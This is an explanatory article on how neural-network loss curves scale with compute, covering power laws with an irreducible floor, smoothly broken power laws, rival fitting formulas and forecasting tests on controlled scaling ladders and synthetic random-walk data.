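# Bending, breaks and saturation in neural network loss curves at large scale

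## Loss curves, power laws and what a bend on the plot can mean

Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until their predictions fit a body of training data. The loss measures how far the predictions still miss. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average cross-entropy on held-out data, which is text the model did not train on. This average is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 5%; at 2 nats, it is about 14%.

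Developers can lower the loss by using more compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in training. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and on a plot with two logarithmic axes the curve lies close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. To predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, developers train a set of small models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to thousands of times more compute. The forecast holds only as far as the line stays straight, and several groups have reported curves that bend, switch to a shallower slope or flatten out.

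### What a loss curve plots

Each point on these curves is a separate training run, whereas the more familiar training curve follows one model's loss from the start of training to the end. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) already makes this distinction. The separate runs form a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with one recipe, so that as little as possible changes between them except scale.

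The compute C needed to train a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter per token for the model's prediction and about four for the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. This gives C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller model trained on more.

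Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off at DeepMind with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. For every budget, the plot of loss against model size formed a valley, because very small models lacked capacity and very large ones were trained on too few tokens. The bottom of each valley is the lowest loss achievable with that budget, and the curve through these minima is the compute-optimal frontier. When researchers ask whether "the" loss curve bends, they usually mean this frontier, since the loss across a series of models can flatten just because one resource was scaled up too little.

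### The basic laws and their origin

The simplest law with a limit built in has three constants:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however much compute, data and model size increase. Text is not fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero. L − E is the excess loss, the part that scaling can remove. The exponent α sets how fast the excess loss falls as compute grows, and a smaller α means that the same proportional reduction takes more compute. A sets the height of the curve.

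Hestness and colleagues at Baidu did much to establish the pattern, though for data rather than compute. They cut datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into shards of doubling size, searched for the best model size for each shard, and found straight lines on logarithmic axes in every domain. The exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that earlier theory had predicted. Language models had the smallest exponents, about 0.066 for word-level models and 0.094 for character-level ones, so improving their accuracy would take far more data than in the other domains.

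Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to transformers and to compute. In their laws, which have no floor, the loss falls with compute as C^(-0.050) when model size is well chosen, as N^(-0.076) when only parameters are limited (so doubling them lowers the loss by about 5%), and as D^(-0.095) when only data is limited. They saw no departure from straight lines across eight orders of magnitude in compute, but wrote that the trends must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy, meaning it is inherently somewhat unpredictable.

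Their equations also implied a limit to the fitted trend. By their estimate, the best use of compute let the training data grow only as about C^0.26, so the loss could fall no faster than about C^(-0.03), which is slower than the fitted C^(-0.050). The two lines cross at a loss of about 1.7 nats and a compute near 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point. Two years later, however, Hoffmann and colleagues contradicted the estimate of data growth, finding that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion.

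Formulas with two resources and a floor followed. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had already proposed a joint function of data and model size. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a separate floor for each domain outside text and plotted the excess loss, but for language it showed only the full loss. Hoffmann and colleagues then wrote the form that most later work takes as its reference:

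L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The law for compute alone follows from this one. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. There, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink as C^(-γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β), so the frontier has the form E + K·C^(-γ), where K is a constant. The published exponents give γ ≈ 0.154. (A and α have different values in the two laws; γ in the second corresponds to α in the first.) *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant when the two exponents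 are close.

The constants deserve less trust than the form. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original paper, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published fit did not describe it adequately. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) argues that the two-resource formula has little theoretical support and often fits measured losses worse than a small neural network trained to interpolate them. However, a floor plus a single power of compute still fits the frontier extracted using that network. The paper also stresses that when one resource is held fixed, the offset in the loss curve depends on the value of that resource, so the offset is not the floor E.

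Researchers still fit power laws without a floor. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits its compute-optimal losses with a straight line on logarithmic axes, as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020.

### Hestness's three regions

If the loss has a floor, the straight stretch of its curve must end somewhere, and it has a beginning too. Hestness and colleagues divided the curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the model has seen too little to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers, which chose among 1,000 categories, showed this plateau. With fewer than roughly 25 training images per category, the loss stayed at or above 6.9 nats, which is the logarithm of 1,000 and the loss from blind guessing. In the power-law region, each new example improves predictions on unseen data, and the loss falls at a steady rate. In the irreducible region, the curve flattens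 at a lower bound. That bound includes both the randomness of the data and defects such as wrong labels, so a measured floor can lie above the true entropy of the subject.

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) confirmed the irreducible region only on toy problems, and none of its real applications had reached it. Its sequel, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), still placed most large-scale applications in the power-law region. The sketch shows sharp corners between regions, but the formula L = E + A·C^(-α) gives a smooth curve because the floor, E, affects the loss from the start and its influence grows gradually. A curve can therefore look straight over a long range while approaching a limit.

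### Why the raw curve bends while the exponent stays constant

How strongly the floor affects the plot follows from a short calculation. The measured slope is the steepness of the raw loss curve on log-log axes at a given point, the percentage by which the loss falls for each one-percent increase in compute. Differentiating L = E + A·C^(-α) with respect to log C gives −α·A·C^(-α), which equals −α(L − E). Dividing by L turns this into a change in log L, and dropping the minus sign leaves

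measured slope = α·(L − E)/L

The factor (L − E)/L is the share of the loss that scaling can still remove. The measured slope equals the exponent α only when E is zero. If E is positive, the slope is smaller than α and shrinks as the loss falls, even though α stays constant. For example, if α = 0.1 and E = 1.5 nats, half of the loss is excess at L = 3 and the measured slope is 0.05. At L = 2, only a quarter is excess and the slope is 0.025. Someone reading the raw plot might conclude that the scaling behavior had changed, although the excess loss follows the same power law throughout.

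*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a definition in which the excess loss is the quantity with a constant logarithmic slope. Once the floor is subtracted, the loss plots as a straight line on log-log axes wherever the law holds.

Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting the floor from a fit can make the exponent too small by a factor of more than two. On an image-reconstruction problem, *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) found smaller slopes for the raw error than for the error above the optimum. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of training runs yields an exponent of 0.044 with no floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99 nats. A review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), notes that power laws with an offset have produced exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for classification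 error, larger than those of Hestness and colleagues, though these come from different experiments.

The exponents of Kaplan and Hoffmann are closer than they look, because Kaplan's 0.050 is a slope of the raw loss and Hoffmann's 0.154 is an exponent of the excess loss. With Hoffmann's published constants, the raw frontier has a slope of 0.05 at a loss of about 2.5 nats. The slope is steeper at higher losses and shallower at lower ones, reaching about 0.02 near 1.94 nats. The two groups used different text and different tokens, so the match is only an illustration, but it removes the apparent threefold disagreement.

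The floor also changes the price of progress. Solving the one-resource law for compute gives the multiplier needed to move from a loss L1 to a lower loss L2:

C2/C1 = ((L1 − E)/(L2 − E))^(1/α)

In the example above, going from 3 nats to 2.5 reduces the excess loss from 1.5 to 1.0 and requires scaling up by a factor of 1.5^10, about 58. The next half nat, from 2.5 to 2, halves the excess loss and requires a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Halving the excess always requires a factor of 2^(1/α), which is very sensitive to the exponent. At α = 0.05 it would be about a million. The table compares this curve with a straight line that has the same slope at 3 nats.

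| Loss (nats) | Excess loss above E = 1.5 | Measured slope | Compute with floor 1.5 and α = 0.1 | Compute on a straight line of slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.040 | 58 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 59,000 | 3,300 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 60 million | 48,000 |

The two curves agree to within a factor of two over the first half nat, but by 1.75 nats they differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A forecaster whose ladder of training runs ended at 2.5 nats would have had little warning of this gap.

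### Bend, break and saturation

A bend is any visible change in the measured slope, whatever its cause. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues found that straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier had different slopes, and they left the matter to future work. A bend can come from a floor, a real change in the rate of learning, or a fault in the experiment, such as a learning rate that suits small models but not large ones.

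A break is a change from one power law to another with a different exponent. After a break toward a smaller exponent, the excess loss still falls as a power of compute, but halving it again takes a larger multiple of compute than before. Formulas for such curves join two or more power laws and need extra constants for each join. Saturation is the levelling-off of the loss toward a limit. A single power law with a positive floor produces saturation without a break, but a curve can have both.

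A plot of the raw loss does not always distinguish a break in the power law from saturation at a floor. Suppose a ladder of training runs ends at a loss of 2 nats, and its measured log-log slope has fallen from 0.05 at 3 nats to 0.025. The developer wants to know how much compute she needs to reach 1.75 nats. If she ignores the bend and extends the earlier slope, she will estimate about 14 times the compute of the last run. If there was a break and the floor is low enough to neglect, the new exponent is 0.025 and she needs about 210 times. If the exponent was 0.1 all along and the floor is 1.5 nats, she needs 1,024 times. For a target of 1.5 nats, the estimates are some 300 times on the earlier slope, about 99,000 times after a break, and no finite amount under saturation.

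Further gains take increasing amounts of compute in all three cases, because diminishing returns are already part of a power law. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, every 10% cut in the loss takes about eight times the compute, at any scale. A bend may mean that this factor is itself growing, either toward a new constant value or without limit. Real data can leave this question open. The runs behind the exponents of 0.044 and 0.065 have also been fitted with two exponents, 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. The compute needed for the next gain depends on whether real loss curves are straight, broken or saturating.

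## Formulas for a loss curve whose slope changes

The smoothly broken power law joins straight segments on log-log axes through gradual bends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta et al., 2022) took the idea from astrophysics, where researchers use such formulas for quantities like the energy spectrum of cosmic rays. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) had already given a version with one break, but only in passing and without fitting it to data.

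### The smoothly broken power law

The formula is

y = a + b·x^(-c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i·f_i), with i running from 1 to n

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the resource that grows (compute, data or parameters), and n is the number of breaks. ∏ means the product of the brackets, one for each break. With no breaks, the formula reduces to the power law with a floor from the previous section, with a, b and c0 in place of E, A and α. Each break adds three constants. The break occurs at x = d_i, c_i is the change in slope, and f_i is the width of the transition, with small values giving a sharp corner and large values a gentle curve. A formula with one break has six constants, compared with three for a power law with a floor.

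Each bracket works like a switch. Far below d_i, the ratio x/d_i is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has no effect. Far above d_i, the 1 inside the bracket becomes negligible, f_i cancels out, and the bracket shrinks as (x/d_i)^(-c_i), which adds c_i to the slope. For one break, the slope of the excess loss at any point is

slope = c0 + c1·w, where w = (x/d1)^(1/f1) / (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))

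The weight w rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the break. The slope is therefore c0 well before the break and c0 + c1 well after it. Progress slows if c1 is negative and speeds up if it is positive.

The table compares three values of c1 for an example curve with no floor, c0 = 0.06 and f1 = 1. The smallest model has a loss of 4 nats, and the break is at 1,000 times the smallest run's compute.

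| Compute, relative to smallest run | No break (slope 0.06) | c1 = −0.03 (slope falls to 0.03) | c1 = +0.03 (slope rises to 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 (the break) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.47 | 2.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.42 |

Before the break, cutting the loss by 10% takes about 6 times the compute. After the break, the same cut takes about 34 times the compute if progress has slowed, or about 3 times if progress has sped up.

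The constant f1 sets the width of the transition. For the change in slope to go from 10% to 90% complete, x must grow by a factor of 81^f1, which is 81 at f1 = 1, 3 at f1 = 0.25 and 43 million at f1 = 4. A very wide break can so span an entire scaling ladder and appear only as slight curvature. If the floor a is positive, these slopes apply to the excess loss.

### Rival formulas

Several simpler formulas also produce a changing slope. Caballero and colleagues credit the shifted power law to Zhai and colleagues (2021) and Bansal and colleagues (2022):

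y = a·(x + d)^b + c, with b negative

At small x the shift d dominates, and the loss stays flat at the level of random guessing. Once x is much larger than d, the loss follows an ordinary power law down to the floor c. This form describes the start of a curve, the small-data region that Hestness and colleagues identified. A second formula with the same name, a·(x^(-1) + d)^b with b positive, begins as a power law and levels off at a·d^b. Readers comparing results for the "shifted" form need to check which of the two was fitted, because *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives the first in its text and a form of the second in a table.

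Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) built both limits into one equation. In the notation used here, with L0 for the loss of random guessing and k and B as fitted constants, it is

(L − E)/(L0 − L)^k = B·x^(-c)

As x grows, the right-hand side falls from a large value toward zero, so L falls from near L0 toward the floor E. With k = 0, the equation reduces to a power law with a floor. For positive k, the slope of the excess loss starts near zero and rises toward c, so the formula can represent a slow start but not an excess loss that later begins to fall more slowly.

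Slowing is what the sum of two power laws describes:

L = a + b·C^(-c) + e·C^(-f)

(Here f is an exponent, unrelated to the width f_i.) *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares training algorithms on language models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. It uses this form, which it calls a "broken power-law", and fits a single floor a for all the algorithms, which is sensible because they train on the same text.

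With positive b and e, this sum can only flatten. Write u for the first falling term and v for the second, and let c be the larger exponent. The slope of the excess loss is the average of the two exponents, weighted by the size of each term:

slope = (c·u + f·v)/(u + v)

As compute grows, u shrinks faster than v, so the weight moves toward the smaller exponent f. The slope therefore falls from c toward f and can never rise. In the broken form, by contrast, c1 can have either sign.

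Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, show that a sum of two power laws is a special case of the one-break formula. Factoring out b·C^(-c) gives c0 = c, c1 = −(c − f) and a width of 1/(c − f), so the smaller the change in slope, the wider the transition. For exponents of 0.06 and 0.03, getting from 10% to 90% of the change would take more than 60 orders of magnitude of compute. With exponents as small as those of language models, the sum cannot produce a visible corner, so a sharp bend in such a curve would need a different explanation.

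The power law with a floor is also a sum of this kind, with a second exponent of zero. It has the same shape as a break at which the slope drops from c0 to zero, located where the loss is twice the floor. In the previous section's example, which has a floor of 1.5 nats, the break is at a loss of 3 nats.

### Extrapolation tests

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken form on a public benchmark of scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released. They fitted each formula to the smaller runs and compared its forecasts with the held-out larger runs. To choose the number of breaks, n, they suggest setting aside the largest of the fitted points, trying several values of n, and keeping the one that best predicts those points. They measured error as the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, which is close to a percentage error when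 errors are small.

The broken form gave the best forecast on 69% of the 72 vision tasks, and the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came second with 14%. On the 20 language tasks, the broken form was best on 75%, against 10% for the runners-up. However, these totals combine very different quantities. The vision tasks measure the error rate of image classifiers that have seen only a few labelled examples per category, and half of the language tasks measure error rates on test questions. Such error rates often stay flat and then improve quickly, or get worse before they improve, and the simpler formulas cannot represent either pattern.

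Only five of the 20 curves show held-out language-model loss, the measure that matters for scaling language models. The broken form had the lowest forecast error on three of those five. The table gives the forecast errors in percent.

| Model parameters | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | Shifted power law | Alabdulmohsin form | Broken form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.13 | **0.10** |
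| 453 million | 1.65 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.074 | **0.059** |
| 262 million | 1.55 | 0.092 | 0.40 | 0.092 | **0.079** |
| 134 million | 1.43 | 0.15 | **0.065** | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 16.8 million | 0.64 | **0.030** | 0.16 | **0.030** | 0.043 |

Adding a floor to the plain power law cuts the error by a factor of about 10 to 20. Then adding a break changes the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is under two thousandths of a nat at a loss of 2.5. In two of the three wins, the reported error ranges of the broken form and the power law with a floor overlap. But the broken form won on all five machine-translation curves, which also measure cross-entropy, in one case by a wide margin.

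Caballero and colleagues' longest extrapolation uses losses that OpenAI published with GPT-4, measured on the company's internal code. The curve they fitted to the small models reaches GPT-4's loss at more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The distance is impressive, but the test has only one held-out point, and its value was public when they made the fit.

### Flexibility and later tests

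A formula with enough segments can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve has breaks. Caballero and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that forecasting is a different test from fitting, that nobody knew beforehand whether the form would extrapolate well, and that it did so with few breaks, often just one. In their ethics statement, they also give relatively high probability to variants of the broken power law being the "true" form of many scaling curves, perhaps all.

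The 2026 paper makes the objection precise by showing that, on log-log axes, the formula is equivalent to a small neural network with one hidden unit per break. A standard theorem implies that, with enough breaks, such a formula can approximate any positive continuous curve over a bounded range as closely as one likes. The claim that loss curves are broken power laws with an unlimited number of breaks therefore cannot be refuted. It becomes testable only when someone limits the number of breaks and checks the formula's forecast.

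To show that flexibility alone does not explain the results, Caballero and colleagues compared four formulas that can all approximate the same curves but have different structures built in. All four handle several resources at once, such as data, parameters and training steps. The plainest extends the broken form to several variables. The most structured, called the unified law, adds floors as separate terms and sets separate limits for each resource and for random guessing. The unified law gave the best forecast on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, while the plain form was best on 2 vision tasks and no language tasks. Since all four are equally flexible, the difference must come from the structure. This answers the objection better than the 2022 response did.

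One of those language tasks uses the data of Hoffmann and colleagues. The forecast error on held-out loss was 1.7% for Hoffmann's two-resource formula, 1.0% for the plain broken form and 0.4% for the unified law. The unified law also lets model size and training length interact, which Hoffmann's formula does not allow, so these results do not establish a break along the compute-optimal frontier. They are also not an independent check of the approach, because the first author is the same as in 2022.

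In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) independently refitted the broken form and competing formulas as baselines for their own method, a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves to forecast real ones. On the image tasks, the broken form and the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had nearly the same average error (0.0406 and 0.0415). On the five language-model loss curves, the broken form had a larger error (0.0016) than a power law with a floor (0.0010) or the Alabdulmohsin form (0.0009).

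The other formulas' errors in this comparison match their averages in the 2022 table, but the broken form's error is more than twice its 2022 average of about 0.0007. Its accuracy probably depends heavily on the fitting procedure, because it has six or more constants and can fit the same points almost equally well in several ways. On a larger collection of 192 language-model curves, it had the highest error of the five formulas, 0.0998. A power law with a floor had an error of 0.0545, though a few of its fits failed. The broken form did best on curves with double descent, which need its flexibility because the error falls, rises and falls again. The broken form's error on these curves was 0.0468, about half that of the next-best formula.

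Lee and colleagues also trained versions of their forecaster with and without breaks in the artificial curves. Including breaks improved forecasts on images and on double descent. On the language datasets it left the average error unchanged at 0.015 and made the forecaster's estimates of its own uncertainty slightly worse. They suggest that the language curves are too simple to need the extra shapes. The curves were all of modest length, though, so a break that appears only at larger scale would not have been in the data.

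Researchers in other fields have used only one break, which reduces the risk of overfitting. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas and finds that a broken power law best describes how loss falls with data, while a power law with a floor best describes how it falls with model size. It also fixes the width of the broken power law's transition at f1 = 1. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, includes one-break versions of the 2022 and 2026 formulas among its baselines. It fits them to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tests them on models with 4 and 8 billion.

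### Breaks beyond the data

The broken form can describe a break already in the data, but Caballero and colleagues found that it cannot forecast one. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size to remove noise. The curve breaks sharply at about 415 examples, and the loss then falls much faster. They needed points from runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break, to forecast the rest of the curve accurately.

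Noise was part of the reason. To measure its effect, they generated noise-free points from the fitted formula and repeated the forecast. It still failed unless it included points at sizes of at least 415 examples, which is essentially where the break occurs. Even an unlimited number of training runs at smaller sizes would therefore not have been enough.

If the slowing curve from the table above had a sharp break of width f1 = 0.1, the loss at half the compute of the break would differ from the unbroken line by only about three parts in a million, far below any realistic measurement error. Points measured up to there contain practically no information about where the break is or how large it will be. A gentle break changes the loss earlier, and with f1 = 1 the loss is already 0.3% off the line at a tenth of the break's compute. Very precise measurements might detect that, although it would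 be hard to tell apart from a slightly wrong exponent.

Caballero and colleagues also conclude that if another sharp break lies far enough above the largest run, no existing method can forecast the curve beyond it. If a sharp break lies far below the largest run, the points before it are often useless, and a forecaster may do better to fit only the later ones. In one of their examples, however, only a single fitted point lay above the last break, so the forecast had to use the earlier points as well. They attribute their poor forecasts on some vision and language tasks to a similar problem, in which the largest fitted run fell near or before a break and there were too few points to tell a real break from noise.

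The 2026 paper finds the same limit when several resources vary at once. Its test case is a puzzle in which a network must learn which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer, and the loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. Forecasts past a break were accurate only when some of the fitted points were close to it.

Lee and colleagues trained their forecaster only on cases in which a falling curve had already passed its last break, because they considered a later break too hard to predict from the points before it. They also note that when the last few points barely improve, the loss may be levelling off near its floor or may be on a plateau just before a steep drop, and the fitted points alone may not show which.

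## Curvature found in controlled scaling experiments

Most of the forecasting tests above use collections of published curves, which mix recipes, tokenizers and data. Training a whole scaling ladder with one recipe isolates the effect of size on the shape of the curve. Few groups have done this over a wide enough range to detect a bend, and the most detailed analysis comes from a study with a different purpose.

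### One ladder and three fits

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses a formula for loss against compute to work out how much compute each training algorithm saves. The researchers trained transformers of 45.7 million to 2.62 billion parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had made standard. The smallest run took about 4×10^16 FLOP and the largest about 7×10^20, roughly 19,000 times as much.

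The baseline algorithm was AdamW, the usual method for updating a language model's parameters. For models up to about 510 million parameters (not counting vocabulary tables), the researchers searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For larger models, they used a rule extrapolated from that search. They estimate that a learning rate off by 50% would add only about 0.003 nats to the loss. All runs used the same random seed, so these experiments don't directly show how much the loss varies between repeated runs.

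The exponents quoted earlier come from the AdamW losses: 0.044 with no floor, 0.065 with a floor near 0.99 nats, and the pair 0.115 and 0.032 with a fitted floor near 0.1. The paper's tables differ slightly (0.043, 0.065, and the pair 0.125 and 0.034) and also list the other constants needed to extend each curve. The calculation below extends the curves from the largest run, which has a loss of about 2.5 nats, and gives all compute figures as multiples of that run's compute.

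| | No floor | Floor, one exponent | Floor, two exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor (nats) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Exponent | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.125 and 0.034 |
| Compute to halve the excess loss | 10 million | 43,000 | 85 million |
| Loss at that point | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| Compute to reach 2.25 nats | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Compute to reach 2.0 nats | 190 | 480 | 360 |
| Compute to reach 1.75 nats | 4,200 | 36,000 | 15,000 |

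The halving figures in the table differ by a factor of about 2,000, but they measure different improvements because each fit has a different floor. Halving the excess over the floor brings the loss to 1.74 nats in one fit and 1.25 in another. The halving figures are also very sensitive to rounding in the exponent. Changing it from 0.043 to 0.044 lowers the no-floor figure from 10 million to 7 million.

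The fits agree much better when compared on a common target loss. All three predict that lowering the loss by another quarter of a nat would take 12 to 17 times the compute of the largest run. Their predictions diverge at lower losses, but not in the order the exponents suggest. The two-exponent fit has the smallest large-scale exponent, yet it reaches every loss in the table with less compute than the single exponent with a floor, because its floor is much lower.

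### How large the bend is

The researchers describe the larger exponent as governing rapid early improvement and the smaller one as governing slow gains at scale, but their constants imply a much milder change. In the smallest model, the steep term contributes about 0.7 nats to the loss and the slow term about 3.1. The two terms would be equal only at around 4×10^9 FLOP, ten million times less compute than the smallest run used. The slope of the excess loss therefore falls only from about 0.051 to 0.042 along the ladder and never comes close to 0.125. Taken alone, exponents of 0.115 and 0.032 would mean that halving the excess loss takes about 400 times and 2.5 billion times as much compute, respectively, but neither factor applies anywhere on the ladder.

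In both curved fits, the measured slope of the raw loss falls from about 0.049 at the smallest model to 0.040 at the largest. Cutting the loss by 10% therefore takes about 9 times the compute for the smallest model and about 15 times for the largest.

This bend is large enough to be evidence against a straight line. The plain power law is about 0.05 nats below the two curved fits at the smallest model, and its R², the share of the variation in loss that a fit accounts for, is 0.9988. The single power law with a floor has an R² of 0.9998, and adding a second exponent brings no measurable gain, with an R² of 0.99977. Computed from the published constants, the two curved fits stay within about 0.005 nats of each other along the whole ladder, which is about the estimated increase in loss from a badly chosen learning rate.

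### Counting compute differently

The case for a second exponent gets much stronger when the researchers include the embedding tables in the compute count, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. The figures above leave out these tables, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works on and convert its output back into tokens. In the smallest model, the vocabulary table is larger than the rest of the network, and including it multiplies the compute by about 3.7. In the largest model, it adds only about 5%. Including the tables therefore shifts the small runs to the right on the plot and barely moves the large ones, which steepens the left end of the curve.

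With this count, a single power law with a floor fits noticeably worse (R² of 0.9971), while two exponents, 0.211 and 0.030, fit almost perfectly (0.99996). The slope of the excess loss now falls from about 0.069 to 0.040. The researchers note that the embedding tables make the scaling look steeper at small sizes. A third count, introduced by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, leaves out the tables but includes the computation used for attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. With that count, the single power law with a floor fits well again (0.9997).

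None of these counts is complete. The first gives a simpler curve but leaves out real multiplications at the output, so it is not necessarily the right one. But the three counts differ by less than 15% for the largest model, and the difference shrinks as models grow. The evidence for a second exponent therefore comes mainly from small models, whose vocabulary tables take up much of the compute, and little can be inferred from it about models thousands of times larger.

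The floor is poorly determined too. The researchers refitted the AdamW runs, counting the tables, with different upper limits on the floor. With a limit of 0.11 nats, the fit returned a floor of 0.013 and an exponent of 0.048. With a limit of 2 nats, it returned 0.885 and 0.068, and with their default limit, 1.046 and 0.074. A higher floor fits these data better, so the search limited to 0.11 should have ended at that limit. It stopped at 0.013, which suggests that the fitting routine did not always find the best value. Some of the spread in published exponents may come from such fitting errors.

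The bend does not depend on the training algorithm. Five algorithms, each with its own tuned learning rates, gave nearly the same pair of exponents on the count with tables, 0.211 to 0.218 and 0.029 to 0.030. AdamW needed up to 40% more compute than the best algorithm to reach the same loss, but the researchers concluded that this difference shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. All five fits were constrained to share one floor, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence.

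### Slopes in earlier ladders

The same researchers collected the exponents of ten earlier studies. Excluding OpenAI's GPT-4, the exponents fitted without a floor all lie between 0.048 and 0.056, although the largest runs behind them range from about 10^20 to 4.5×10^23 FLOP. The researchers suggest that the common value of about 0.05 may be an average over phases with different exponents.

If the curve flattens with scale, longer ladders should have smaller slopes. The three longest, from GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), DeepSeek and a study of distributed training called DiLoCo, all have a slope of 0.048. The six shorter ones range from 0.049 to 0.056. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is no larger than the effect of counting compute differently, which moves the AdamW slope between 0.043 and 0.048. The researchers also had to read several of these slopes off published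 plots.

The GPT-4 losses that Caballero and colleagues extrapolated show a much clearer bend. They form the longest curve in the survey, spanning about ten orders of magnitude in compute. A straight line through the digitised points has a slope of 0.067 and an R² of only 0.96. Adding a floor of 0.92 bits per word raises the R² to 0.9999 and the exponent to 0.120, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 320 times the compute. One exponent and a floor are enough to describe the curve. However, the losses are for code rather than general text, and compute is given only as a fraction of GPT-4's total.

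### Random walks and simplified text

Barkeshli and colleagues examined the shape of the curve using data simple enough to analyse exactly. They drew a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from one node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node acts as a token, so predicting the next node is a small version of next-token prediction. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on these sequences, trying 14 learning rates with three random seeds for each setting and keeping the best loss.

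The loss fell toward a floor as a power law, even though neither the graph nor the walks contain one. The average exponent was about 1.03 for model size at fixed data and 0.75 for data at fixed model size. A program that counted how often each node follows another would have a data exponent of 1, so the transformers learned the walks less efficiently than counting would.

To test the form of the law, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted every curve with an exponential decay toward a floor, a natural model of rapid saturation in which the loss nearly reaches its limit within a few multiples of a characteristic scale. The power law always had the smaller mean squared error. They summarise its advantage as 50- to 100-fold when data grows, but the average errors they report for individual experiments give a wider range, from about 6-fold to nearly 400-fold. In the four natural-language experiments,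 the advantage was 6- to 53-fold for data and 6- to 15-fold for model size.

These results make an abrupt levelling-off unlikely within the tested range. They do not show that a single exponent is right, because an exponential is a weak alternative and the comparison did not include a formula with two exponents.

The walks could also be used to test whether a fitted floor is accurate. The best possible loss on a walk is its entropy, the average unpredictability of the next step, which can be calculated from the graph. With about 13 neighbours per node, it is close to the logarithm of 13, or 2.6 nats. Barkeshli and colleagues derive the formula for this entropy but do not compare it with their fitted floors. For their other data, they use the lowest fitted floor in place of the entropy. This gives 5.40 nats for text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 4.04 and 3.81 for text written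 by transformers with one and two layers, and 3.18 for natural language.

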